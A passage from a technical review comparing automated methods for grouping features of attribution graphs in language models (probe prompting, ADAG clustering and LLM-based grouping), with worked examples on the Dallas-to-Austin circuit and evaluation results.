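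The feature must then meet three conditions to count as output-promoting. It is in layer 20, well above the minimum of 7. It peaks on the function words "is" and "the", and Birardi reports that this pattern is highly consistent across the probes. The difference between its activations on function and content words must also reach 50 percent. Its maximum is 63.31, so it passes if no content word raises it above about 31.7. This fits the published map, where most of the activity is on "is" and "the".

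The software names the feature using its strongest peak, which is on "the" in the fourth probe. The next content word is "capital", so the feature becomes "Say (capital)". If the second probe had produced the higher activation, the feature would have been called "Say (Austin)" and joined a different group.

The label "Say (capital)" can mean that the feature makes the model output the word "capital", or that it makes the model name a capital city. The fourth probe fits the literal meaning better, because "capital" is the natural next word after "the seat of government for a state is the". The second probe is harder to explain that way, because "capital" would be a poor continuation of "The capital city of Texas is". The next word should be the name of a city, so a feature that helps the model name capital cities should be active there.

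The seed prompt also ends where the model has to name a capital, and the feature is in the graph because of its influence on the output there. This is some evidence that the feature promotes capital cities, but it isn't conclusive, because influence doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the score of "Austin".

The name "Say (capital)" is not evidence that the group helps Gemma-2-2B choose a capital city as its answer, because the naming rule only copies the content word that follows the strongest peak. Readers who know the diagram that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku will probably assume that it does, since the "say a capital" group has that role there.

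The most direct evidence would be a list of the output tokens that the feature promotes most. If "capital" and "capitals" are at the top, the feature promotes the word itself. If the list contains "Austin", "Sacramento" and "Albany", it promotes the names of capitals. Two more probes could also help. "The seat of government of France is" leads to the name of a capital without using the word, and "The start-up raised money from venture" leads to the word "capital" without involving a city. Strong activity on only one of these sentences would favour the corresponding reading, although a feature that promotes "capital" only in its political sense might be inactive on the sentence about venture capital.

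### Merging the features

Once the features have roles and names, the software merges those that share both into a supernode. Detectors called "Texas", output-promoting features called "Say (Texas)" and relationship features called "(Texas) related" form three separate supernodes. Each feature belongs to at most one supernode.

The method sorts features by role and then by their strongest word, and the rest of the signature has no effect on the grouping. Two features that meet the same rule and have the same strongest word can join the same group even if their activity differs in concentration or strength. In Birardi's first Dallas run, the "Texas" supernode contained five features from layers 0 to 20.

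A stability filter keeps only features that meet the conditions of their role on at least 60 percent of the probes. This means three probes out of five, but also three out of four, which raises the effective requirement to 75 percent. The filter is meant to prevent one odd sentence from creating a group. In the 2025 version, it typically excluded 5 to 10 percent of the features.

Only one of the five probes contains the word "Dallas", so the filter cannot require a Dallas detector to peak on it in three of them. Birardi's output does include a "Dallas" supernode with three features, so probes without the relevant word presumably don't count against a feature. If so, the filter does little to screen features for a concept that appears in only one probe. Writing two or three probes for each important concept would make both the filter and peak consistency more informative.

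### The automatic Dallas groups

Birardi and Paulo placed 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph in eight supernodes, an average of 57 each, and left the other 724 (61 percent) outside those groups. The earlier run, in 2025, started from a much smaller selection and sorted 39 features into 13 supernodes, the largest being "Say (Austin)" with 11 features. The 2026 paper describes 30 to 50 supernodes as typical for a circuit, so eight is low by that standard.

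The result is much larger than the human version on Neuronpedia, which has 22 features in five supernodes by Birardi and Paulo's count. Size alone doesn't show which is better. A person may leave out a feature because it duplicates another or because its role is unclear, while the rules include every feature that meets their thresholds. Whether the extra features belong depends on how the groups behave in interventions such as entity swaps.

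The full procedure takes 14 to 24 minutes per circuit on one L4 graphics processor. In Birardi's breakdown for his first version, generating the graph takes 2 to 5 minutes, writing the probes 1 to 3, measuring the activations 10 to 15, and classifying and naming the features about one. Applying the rules therefore takes little time, and changing a threshold doesn't require new measurements.

That breakdown assumes 40 features and five probes. The Dallas graph would take five to seven hours if measuring time grew in proportion to the number of features, but it doesn't have to. A single pass of the model over a probe contains the information for all features, and Birardi already requested features in batches. The time saved also doesn't account for a person checking the finished labels.

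### Why the rules failed in French

The English probes failed on Birardi's French prompt, "le contraire de 'petit' est". New probes alone might not have been enough, partly because of the naming and role rules.

The English list of function words doesn't include "est", the French for "is", so the software treats it as a content word. A late-layer feature that peaks on "est" before every answer therefore has a function-word share of zero and cannot become an output-promoting feature. It will probably become a detector named "est". Across a whole circuit, these misclassifications would remove the groups that connect the intermediate concepts to the answer.

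Birardi added French probes, extended the blacklist with terms such as "de", "concept" and "process", and corrected some of the resulting groups by hand. The blacklist only prevents a word from becoming a name. To assign the right roles, the software also needs a list of French function words with search directions, such as forward from "est" and backward from "de". Birardi provides examples for French and Spanish but still considers the method unreliable outside English.

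The same problem arises in computer code and mathematics, which have their own connecting symbols. Birardi suggests that "return" or an equals sign might serve the same role as "is" in the English probes. Someone would have to choose these symbols and their search directions before the rules could work. A similar problem occurs in English when a prompt ends in a content word, because a feature that prepares the next word may then peak on a word the software classifies as content.

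### Fixed rules or learned clusters?

Birardi chose fixed rules because a user can trace each assignment to the conditions that produced it, find the one that caused a mistake, and change it. For example, anyone with the activations can discover that the name of feature 74108 depends on a single peak in the fourth probe. A clustering algorithm such as k-means could instead group features whose signatures are close together, but each assignment would then depend on a distance calculated from several measurements at once.

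Birardi set the thresholds by his own judgement after printing the activations and annotating them by hand over several days. He says he refined the thresholds on examples held out from the evaluation, but he also lists as a limitation that all the tuning used circuits that were in the evaluation. The 2025 results therefore cannot show how well the thresholds work on new circuits.

Birardi and Paulo later examined about 8,000 features from four domains, raising and lowering each of the four main thresholds by 10 percent. Between 0.05 and 1.5 percent of the features changed roles, depending on the threshold. This is reassuring for measures that vary continuously, such as sparsity, but less informative for those based on counts. With five peaks or fewer, a feature cannot have a function-word share between 0.80 and 1, so moving the 0.90 threshold by 10 percent has no effect. The test also did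 not vary the order of the rules or the list of function words.

Clustering would avoid some of these choices, but the user would have to decide which measurements to include, how to scale them and, for many algorithms, how many clusters to produce. The clusters would still need names, and the measurements would still depend on the same few probes. The main advantage of clustering is that it can reveal groups that the rules don't provide for. Only such an analysis can test whether the four roles match any natural clusters.

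A decision tree trained on human labels would be a reasonable compromise. Like the fixed rules, it is a series of explicit conditions that users could inspect, but the data would determine the thresholds and their order. Birardi's hand annotations could have been a start, but the tree would need labelled features from many circuits, with some circuits set aside for testing, which requires more of the manual work the method is supposed to replace. For a handful of circuits, the fixed rules are more practical, provided that users treat the names as hypotheses and look at the peaks behind them.

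## How can features be grouped by their causes and effects?

Probe prompting measures where a feature is active and infers its role from the words nearby. Feature 74108 was named "Say (capital)" this way. A more direct approach is to calculate which words of the prompt drive a feature and which possible answers the feature makes more or less likely. ADAG, a pipeline that Arora and colleagues built at Stanford University and the research laboratory Transluce, does this without probe prompts. It runs a set of related questions through the model and traces causes and effects with gradients, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly.

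### What the active token leaves out

Researchers usually name a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. Arora and colleagues argue that this evidence suffers from "locality bias" because it describes the feature only at the token where it is active, although the cause may lie many tokens earlier and the effect many tokens later.

The team tested this on neurons in the MLP layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To study causes, they chose 128 neurons at random from each layer and found the 20 passages of web text that activated each one most. They calculated how much each preceding token contributed to the activation. The nearest eight tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a reader who looked only at the words around the active token would miss more and more of the cause.

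To study effects, researchers took 100 web documents and found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to predicting the correct next token at each position. In layer 0, this neuron acted at an earlier position than the one making the prediction more than half the time. In later layers, the top neurons tended to act closer to the prediction.

These results exclude the marker at the start of every text. In later layers, most of the input attribution goes to that marker, possibly because attention heads default to it when there is no useful information to move from other tokens. Excluding it is sensible because it carries no content, but the causes identified for a late neuron then account for only the smaller part of its attribution.

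### Neurons instead of transcoder features

ADAG can work with transcoder features, but the published experiments use individual neurons. This is surprising, given that most neurons are polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for using neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. On a test of grammatical agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is"), they let about 200 neurons in the base version of the model operate normally and fixed all the others at their average values. The model still preferred the correct verb form almost as strongly as before. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units. Neurons are also part of the original model, so the graph needs no trained substitute or error terms.

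Agreement is a simple contrast, and a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The same paper has a more persuasive example, which uses 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron in layer 23 had the automated description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. By changing only this neuron's activation, Arora and colleagues switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. The description is accurate about where the neuron is active, but omits that the neuron helps the model answer with a capital.

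To choose the neurons for a graph, ADAG multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the sum of the five highest output logits. It keeps the neuron if the result reaches 0.5 percent of that sum. The gradients come from a linear approximation of the model that holds the attention patterns fixed, so ADAG, like other attribution graph methods, misses any effect a neuron has by changing those patterns.

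### The attribution profile

Each feature gets an attribution profile for each prompt, consisting of two lists of numbers. The first is the input attribution, with one entry for each prompt token. If x(i) is the embedding of token i, the list of numbers with which the model represents that token at the start, and f is the feature's activation, then

input attribution of token i = x(i) · ∂f/∂x(i).

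The second list is the output contribution, with one entry for each of the top output logits. For logit y(j),

output contribution to token j = f · ∂y(j)/∂f.

If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the "Austin" logit, the feature contributes 3 to that logit. A feature that lowers the logit has a negative contribution.

The second list provides the evidence missing for feature 74108. It can show whether a feature promotes the word "capital" or the names of capital cities, if both kinds of answer are among the top logits. The activation signatures used in probe prompting do not include this measurement.

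### From profiles to a measure of similarity

ADAG compares two features on one prompt by calculating the cosine similarity of their input attributions and, separately, of their output contributions. For two lists u and v,

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. Overall size doesn't matter. Suppose feature A contributes 3 to "Austin" and 1 to "Texas", and feature B contributes 6 and 2. Their similarity is 1, although B's contributions are twice as large. Feature C, which contributes −3 and −1, has a similarity of −1 to both.

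The next step combines the input similarity a and the output similarity c. ADAG replaces negative values with zero, which gives a⁺ and c⁺, and takes the harmonic mean:

s = 2a⁺c⁺ / (a⁺ + c⁺).

Three invented pairs of features show how this differs from a plain average:

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
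| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. With a plain average, the third pair would still count as slightly similar, because its shared causes would outweigh its opposite effects.

Finally, ADAG averages s over all the prompts on which both features appear in the graph. If a pair scores 0.72 on one prompt and 0 on another, its final similarity is 0.36. Two features that never appear together get a similarity of zero, even if they have the same function on different prompts. A pair that appears together only once keeps its score from that prompt, however unusual the prompt was. With 50 questions about different cities, the scores for many pairs of features specific to one state probably come from a single prompt.

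### Why opposite effects must stay apart

Features A and C from the example might both respond to "Dallas", so grouping features only by their causes would put them together. But A raises the "Austin" logit by 3 and C lowers it by 3. A researcher who suppressed the whole group would see no change in that logit and might conclude that neither feature matters. The group's description would also be worse, because ADAG averages its members' profiles before a language model describes them, and here the average contribution would be zero.

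Arora and colleagues often observed pairs of features with similar inputs but opposite effects on the output. Both features in such a pair can survive pruning because influence ignores signs. Probe prompting has no safeguard against merging them, since two features can peak on the same words but push the answer in opposite directions.

Keeping them apart also produces informative groups. Several of ADAG's clusters contain features that suppress answers, with labels of the form "not[southern capitals]".

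### Dividing the features into clusters

The similarities form a network in which every feature is a node and stronger links join more similar features. Spectral clustering divides this network into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. If S is the matrix of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix containing each feature's total similarity to the others, the method calculates the normalised Laplacian

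L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2).

If the features formed k separate groups with no similarity between them, L would have exactly k zero eigenvalues, and the corresponding eigenvectors would show which features belonged together. Real groups overlap, so ADAG uses the eigenvectors for the k smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the features. K-means then assigns features with nearby coordinates to the same cluster.

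The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, k. Arora and colleagues used 64 clusters for the questions about capitals, 256 for addition and 20 for a set of medical prompts. A small k can merge concepts that a reader would want to separate, and a large k can split one concept across several clusters. ADAG also puts every feature in a cluster, so a feature with no clear role gets a label that may not suit it. Birardi and Paulo's rules, by contrast, left 61 percent of the Dallas features outside their groups.

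### How the clustering methods compare

Arora and colleagues compared their algorithm with several alternatives on the capitals data, using three measures. Size imbalance is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score compares a feature's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

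It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean that clusters overlap. The third measure is the share of pairs within a cluster whose contributions have opposite signs on every output token. The table gives the results for 64 clusters.

| Method | Size imbalance | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Plain mean without negatives, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
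| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Plain mean without negatives, not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward's method on the joined profiles | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on the joined profiles | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

The last three methods join the two halves of each profile into one long list and cluster the lists directly, and they do badly. With 64 clusters, the imbalance would be about 7.9 if one cluster contained every feature, so a value of 7.12 means that one cluster contains almost all of them.

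Normalising the Laplacian reduced the imbalance from 3.05 to 0.39. Switching from a plain to a harmonic mean hardly changed the imbalance, but it reduced opposing pairs from 0.5 percent to essentially none. With 16 clusters, it reduced them from 1.3 to 0.1 percent.

ADAG's silhouette score of 0.19 is not the best in the comparison, and it falls to 0.07 with 16 clusters. Scores this low mean that many features are about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. The other two measures don't show that the clusters are correct either. Real concepts can involve different numbers of features, and the share of opposing pairs doesn't count a pair that disagrees on four output tokens out of five. The comparison is good evidence for choosing this algorithm over the alternatives, but it can't establish that the features form 64 natural groups.

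### Describing the clusters

ADAG describes the causes and effects of each cluster separately, using an explainer and a simulator as in the standard procedure for single features. For the causes, the explainer receives prompts with the most influential tokens highlighted, and the simulator uses the explainer's description to predict the attribution of every token. For the effects, Claude Haiku 4.5 serves as both explainer and simulator, using a scale from −10 to 10 for how much the cluster suppresses or promotes each possible answer. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. ADAG keeps the best of several candidate descriptions for the causes and for the effects, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two into a label of one to three words.

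To compare automatic descriptions with human ones, the team used eight hand-assembled groups for the Dallas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same examples the explainer saw, and the simulator scored them the same way.

| Group | Causes, human | Causes, automatic | Effects, human | Effects, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
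| say a capital | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.518 | 0.727 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On average, the automatic descriptions matched the expert on causes and did much better on effects. However, the comparison favours the automatic descriptions. The language model's score is the best of 20 attempts, and the appendix reports substantial gains from trying 20 candidates instead of five. For effects, the same model wrote and scored the descriptions, using the same prompts for both. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a paper on finding where models store facts, notes that ADAG changes the evidence used for grouping but still depends on language models to produce and score its labels.

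The weakest result is for "say Austin", the group closest to the answer. Its automatic description of causes scored 0.437, the lowest of the eight, and its effects score was also the lowest among the automatic descriptions. This may be because a feature just before the output gathers information from the whole question, so no short phrase describes the tokens that drive it. The group is also less uniform than its name suggests. In the earlier paper by Arora and colleagues, one of its three neurons had a description about words ending in "un".

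### The automatic Dallas circuit

Arora and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions. On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. They then set the neurons in one cluster at a time to zero. Without the cluster "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 percent. Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 percent, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent. Removing "not[southern capitals]" raised "Austin" to 98.4 percent, as expected of a cluster that suppresses southern capitals.

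These effects fit the labels, but they are exceptions. Of the 25 clusters tested on this question, 22 left "Austin" at 94 percent or more when removed. Some of the 22 have labels that seem out of place in a circuit about Texas, such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids". They appear because ADAG made one set of clusters for all the questions, and a few neurons from each of these clusters passed the threshold on this one.

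A more serious problem is that ADAG has probably merged the Dallas and Texas features into one cluster, "Dallas Texas", since no other cluster tested on the question has a label mentioning Texas. The hand-made circuit has separate groups for the two, and the step from one to the other is the main reason for studying this prompt. The attribution profile makes a merge likely because it covers only the two ends of the computation. A Dallas feature and a Texas feature both get their input mainly from the word "Dallas", and both raise "Austin". They differ in that the Dallas feature feeds the Texas feature, but the profile doesn't include links between features.

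The Texas feature should appear on a question about Houston, and the Dallas feature should not. Adding this question would leave their similarity unchanged, because ADAG calculates the similarity of a pair only from prompts on which both appear. The question could help only indirectly, by linking the Texas feature to features for Houston. A similarity measure that also counted how often one feature appears without the other would use this evidence directly. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses co-occurrence to cluster features, based on how often they appear in the same supernode across many circuits.

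Results on two other questions were mixed. When the correct answer was "Sacramento", removing the cluster "Los Angeles California" still left that answer at 89.1 percent, compared with about 93 percent after most other removals. When the correct answer was "Atlanta", the model tended to answer "Georgia" instead. Of the 20 clusters tested on that question, "state name bias" was the only one whose removal put "Atlanta" first, at 43.6 percent against 34.0 percent for "Georgia". The removal corrected the error that the label describes, making this one of the best matches between a label and an effect in the paper.

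The cluster labels are not stable. The appendix lists the same numbered clusters twice, and cluster 36 is labeled "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other. The second label suggests a group for all states rather than just California.

### A larger model, addition and medical advice

Arora and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba model with about four times as many parameters, and found a cleaner circuit. Only two of the 16 clusters tested on the Dallas question were essential, and removing any of the others left the probability of "Austin" above 99 percent. Removing "Austin Dallas capital" lowered it to 2.6 percent, and removing "Sacramento S-capitals" lowered it to 1.0 percent. The second label is too narrow, since neither Sacramento nor the letter S has anything to do with Austin, and the team describes the cluster as a broad one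 for capitals.

Addition was harder to explain by removing single clusters. The team traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers in their dataset in about six hours on four graphics processors, then examined 18 + 24 closely. Many clusters have clear patterns. One labelled "sums near 42" is active mainly when the total is near 40 or 140. But the answer never changed when the team set a single cluster to zero or doubled it. Removing "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at 93.8 percent, about the same as after most other removals.

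Some smaller changes did fit the labels. Removing "correct even operand sums" gave the odd numbers 41 and 43 a combined probability of 4.3 percent, while most other removals left it close to zero. The model probably adds by combining many rough rules, as Nikankin and colleagues (2025) proposed, so the remaining rules are enough when one is missing. Testing clusters in pairs or larger sets would show whether this is right. Until then, finding no effect from removing one cluster is weak evidence that it is irrelevant.

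ADAG also found clusters that matter to safety on a set of prompts to which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes responds with harmful medical advice. One cluster responds to the word "pills" and steers the model towards a safe answer, while another responds to "ridiculous" and makes harmful advice more likely. The labels were again an imperfect guide, since a cluster called "advice safety refusal" contributed more on the prompts that produced harmful advice more often.

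Adding measurements to the clustering could reduce several of these weaknesses. Arora and colleagues designed it so that others can extend the two similarities, and they suggest adding raw activations and the effects of interventions. Activations on probe prompts could also help, because a probe about Houston could distinguish a Texas feature from a Dallas feature even though both have the same causes and effects on the original question.

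### Comparing circuits without labels

For some purposes, researchers can compare graphs without naming any group. Network-motif analysis, which comes from systems biology, counts small patterns of connection, such as two nodes that both feed a third, and checks which occur more often than in comparable random networks. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a tool by Michael J. Kenney that does this for Neuronpedia graphs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used similar counts on graphs whose nodes were token positions rather than features. When a model answered questions about retrieved documents, the graphs of correct answers had longer paths and fewer sets of three unconnected nodes than those of incorrect answers.

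The structure of a computational graph can also help detect errors. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on measures such as the density of the graph and the number of active features per layer. On arithmetic, it rated an incorrect reasoning step as more likely to be wrong than a correct one about 92 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best alternative method. The structural signs of error differed between kinds of task, and someone would still have to interpret the features to find out which concept was involved.

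## How well can a language model group features from their descriptions?

The simplest way to automate grouping is to describe each feature in words and have a language model sort the descriptions. Patel and colleagues built a pipeline in which GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, does both. Once the attribution graph exists, the pipeline needs no further runs of the model under study, because Neuronpedia already has texts that activate each feature. Unlike fixed rules and clustering algorithms, GPT-5 mini can also draw on general knowledge from its training, such as the fact that Dallas is in Texas. This helps it recognise related features, but makes it harder to tell whether a grouping is based on the graph or on that training.

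### From five texts to a named group

GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five activating texts and the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. It also gets the seed prompt, which it is told to use only to resolve ambiguity. It returns a label of up to five words and a short elaboration.

One feature in the Dallas graph got the label "say capital city" because it is active on words such as "in" and "from" before place names and promotes "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra". These tokens show that the feature promotes the names of capitals, whereas the probes did not establish whether feature 74108 does. Another feature got the label "capital (economics)" because it is active on the word "capital" in texts about loans and markets.

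GPT-5 mini groups the features in three phases, and in each one it also receives the seed prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens. It first reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups and leaves out irrelevant features. It then goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group. Finally, it drops irrelevant groups, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

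The instructions partly overlap with Birardi's rules. Features that promote an output must be grouped separately from features that represent the concept itself, and features for function words usually stay ungrouped. But the right level of detail depends on the prompt. For the Dallas prompt, features for several neighbouring states might share one group while features for Texas have their own.

Using a language model to group a graph's features costs about 5 cents for 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for about 585. Even at the higher price, annotating Neuronpedia's first 7,000 graphs would cost about $4,200, while doing it by hand would take years. This estimate doesn't include the time a person would need to check the groups.

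GPT-5 mini receives no information about a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges, so it cannot determine that a Dallas feature feeds a Texas feature. It can still separate the two, because the Dallas feature is active on phrases like "Dallas Morning News" and the Texas feature is active on place names from all over Texas. Arora and colleagues' clustering probably merged them.

### Scoring the groups against human ones

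Patel and colleagues compared their groups with 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer, an open-source tool for generating attribution graphs. The prompts include Michael Jordan's sport in three languages, analogies such as "Mexico:peso :: Europe:", and two simple sums.

The scores ignore the names that the people or the pipeline gave to the groups. Instead, a language model writes a new description of each group from the descriptions of its members, and a judge, also a language model, uses it in two tests:

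- Feature detection: the judge sees ten feature descriptions and has to pick the one that belongs to the group. Guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time.
- Text detection: the judge sees ten texts with their active tokens marked and has to pick the five that activated features in the group. Guessing would get 50 percent right.

The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph. The table shows the results with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

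| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Automatic, 200 most influential features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | – |

The automatic groups do much better than the human ones on feature detection, but the test favours the automatic groups. GPT-5 mini groups features with similar descriptions, and the test checks whether a feature's description resembles that of its group. A person may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their effects on the same later nodes. The three "Digital" features in the invented-acronym example have different descriptions but the same role, so a group containing them could score badly and still reflect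 the circuit correctly.

On raw texts, the pipeline's advantage shrinks to 1.4 percentage points when it groups all features, and disappears when it groups only the top 50, which gives groups closer in size to the human ones. With other judges, the human groups score slightly higher than the full pipeline's, at 81.9 versus 81.3 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.0 versus 70.9 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. With only 15 graphs, these differences are too small to favour either side. The automatic groups appear to be about as coherent as the human ones, which is a good result given that they cost only a few cents.

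The wrong options probably also explain why feature detection rises from 81.9 to 93.4 percent when the pipeline reads every description. If it reads only the top 200, the ungrouped features include many it never read, and some of these would fit its groups. When it reads them all, the ungrouped features are mostly ones it classified as irrelevant, so they are easy to rule out. People also left most of each graph ungrouped, so it is fairer to compare their 66.6 percent with the pipeline's 80.8 percent for the top 50.

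None of the wrong options come from other groups, so a high score shows that the pipeline can tell Dallas and Texas features from the features it left out, but not that it can tell them from each other.

The pipeline improved on the human groups in some cases. For a French prompt about the season after spring, the pipeline produced a "say summer" group, while the human version had a broader group for times of year. For the French prompt about Michael Jordan, both versions included basketball, but the pipeline also found a group promoting "football", a competing answer.

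### Did GPT-5 mini find Texas or infer it?

Patel and colleagues wrote 100 test prompts with a known intermediate step, in the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Half were about US states and half about other countries. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Of the graphs for the other three prompts, two contained a suitable feature that the pipeline did not group, and one contained none. The team found the groups by searching the labels for the place's name, then corrected matching errors by hand.

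Since these graphs kept only the 40 to 80 most influential features, the result suggests, if the labels are right, that the intermediate place is prominent in Gemma-2-2B's computation on nearly every prompt. But GPT-5 mini could have inferred "Texas" without any evidence from the features. Its input included "Dallas" in the prompt and, if Gemma-2-2B predicted well, "Austin" among the predictions. It had the prompt both when it described each feature and when it grouped them.

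The instructions require a group's name to come from the descriptions of its members. But they also require GPT-5 mini to prefer specific places to general categories and to keep intermediate reasoning steps in group names, both of which make "Texas" more likely. Some of the names they list to avoid, such as "containment verb" and "location clause", seem to come from prompts about capitals. The team may therefore have tuned the instructions on the kind of prompt used in the test.

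The risk is greatest for vague features. Suppose a feature is active on the names of many southern states and cities. Someone who saw only its texts might label it "southern places", but someone who had also read the Dallas prompt might label it "Texas", which the search would count as a success.

Patel and colleagues also changed the activations of their groups. Setting a group's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered the prompt correctly. Birardi and Paulo object in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that researchers often don't use causal interventions to validate labels based on activating texts. This experiment partly answers that objection by showing that the groups affect the answer, but it doesn't confirm their labels, since a group of Dallas features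 mislabeled "Texas" would probably have a similar effect.

Two easy controls would help. The first is to remove every feature for the intermediate place from a graph and run the grouping again with the same prompt and predictions. The 97 successes would be strong evidence that GPT-5 mini relies on the features if it almost never produced a "Texas" group in this test, but weak evidence if it still produced one in many cases.

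The second control would combine the Dallas prompt and its predictions with features from the Oakland graph. GPT-5 mini would have to write the descriptions of these features without seeing either prompt. It should then name a group "California" if it relies on the descriptions, or "Texas" if it relies on the prompt. Hiding the prompt would be less informative, because GPT-5 mini also needs it to decide which features are relevant.

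Patel and colleagues later got a result resembling the first control when they repeated the test with the model's own MLP neurons in place of transcoder features. For the prompt about the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a Vermont group but the neuron graph did not, although GPT-5 mini could have inferred Vermont equally well in both cases. This shows that the pipeline doesn't always fill in the missing state, but a single example isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

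### Transcoder features are easier to group than neurons

The team built the neuron graphs with ADAG's code and kept the top 150 neurons in each. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs can mean different things, so GPT-5 mini wrote a separate description for each. Each node then got the description that matched the sign of its activation.

The pipeline grouped 21.6 percent of the neurons and 60.2 percent of the transcoder features. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that many neurons don't represent one clear concept, which fits the usual view of neurons as polysemantic. But the size of the gap is misleading, because the neuron graphs averaged about 148 nodes and the transcoder graphs only 45. The neuron graphs therefore included more nodes of low influence, which are less likely to fit a group.

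In the comparison with human groups, the pipeline read the top 150 transcoder features on those 15 prompts and grouped an average of 68.1 of them, or 45 percent. The prompts are different, but the result suggests that transcoder features would keep a clear advantage in graphs of equal size, though a smaller one than the published figures imply.

The neuron graphs also had fewer groups for competing answers. For the prompt about the state containing Wilmington, whose expected answer is Dover, the transcoder graph had groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey that the neuron graph lacked. These results don't show that neurons are a poor basis for circuits, because Arora and colleagues group neurons by their causes and effects, which doesn't require each neuron to have a clear description.

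### High scores without an explanation of addition

Grouping features from their descriptions showed a more basic weakness on arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one that works out the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Groups that revealed this mechanism might have names like "6 plus 9" or "sum near 90".

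Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 sums of two- and three-digit numbers and got groups such as "plus sign", "digit tokens", "year digits" and "digits and currency". A language model then classified the names of all 1,885 groups. It classified 65 percent as describing tokens on the surface of the text and 29 percent as describing the output of a number. Only 12 names, fewer than 1 percent, described a step in the calculation.

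These groups nevertheless scored 87 percent on feature detection and 70 percent on text detection in a sample of 20 graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. The same caution applies to the comparison with human groups, because a person and a language model can produce equally coherent groups even if only one of them has understood the circuit.

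Five texts are probably too few to show what a feature involved in addition does. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 may be active on dates, prices and page numbers, so "year digits" is a reasonable description of a few examples. The pattern shows only across many pairs of numbers. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 sums and found clusters such as "sums near 42", although in a different model.

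The instructions may have made the problem worse. Under them, GPT-5 mini has to discard groups that describe a token's shape instead of its meaning, and "numbers ending in 6" could count as such a group. Some of the expected features may also have been missing from the graphs, since the evidence for the two paths comes from earlier work rather than from these Gemma-2-2B graphs. Inspecting a few graphs by hand, with each feature's activations plotted for many pairs of numbers, would show whether the features were present.

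### Searching a thousand graphs

Automated annotation also makes it practical to look for circuits that researchers hadn't thought of. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia for which Gemma-2-2B's most likely next word was correct but had a probability of at most 0.8. After the pipeline grouped the features, GPT-5.4 rated each graph on five criteria, including hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The team used the ratings to select ten graphs for review, and two of them seemed interesting.

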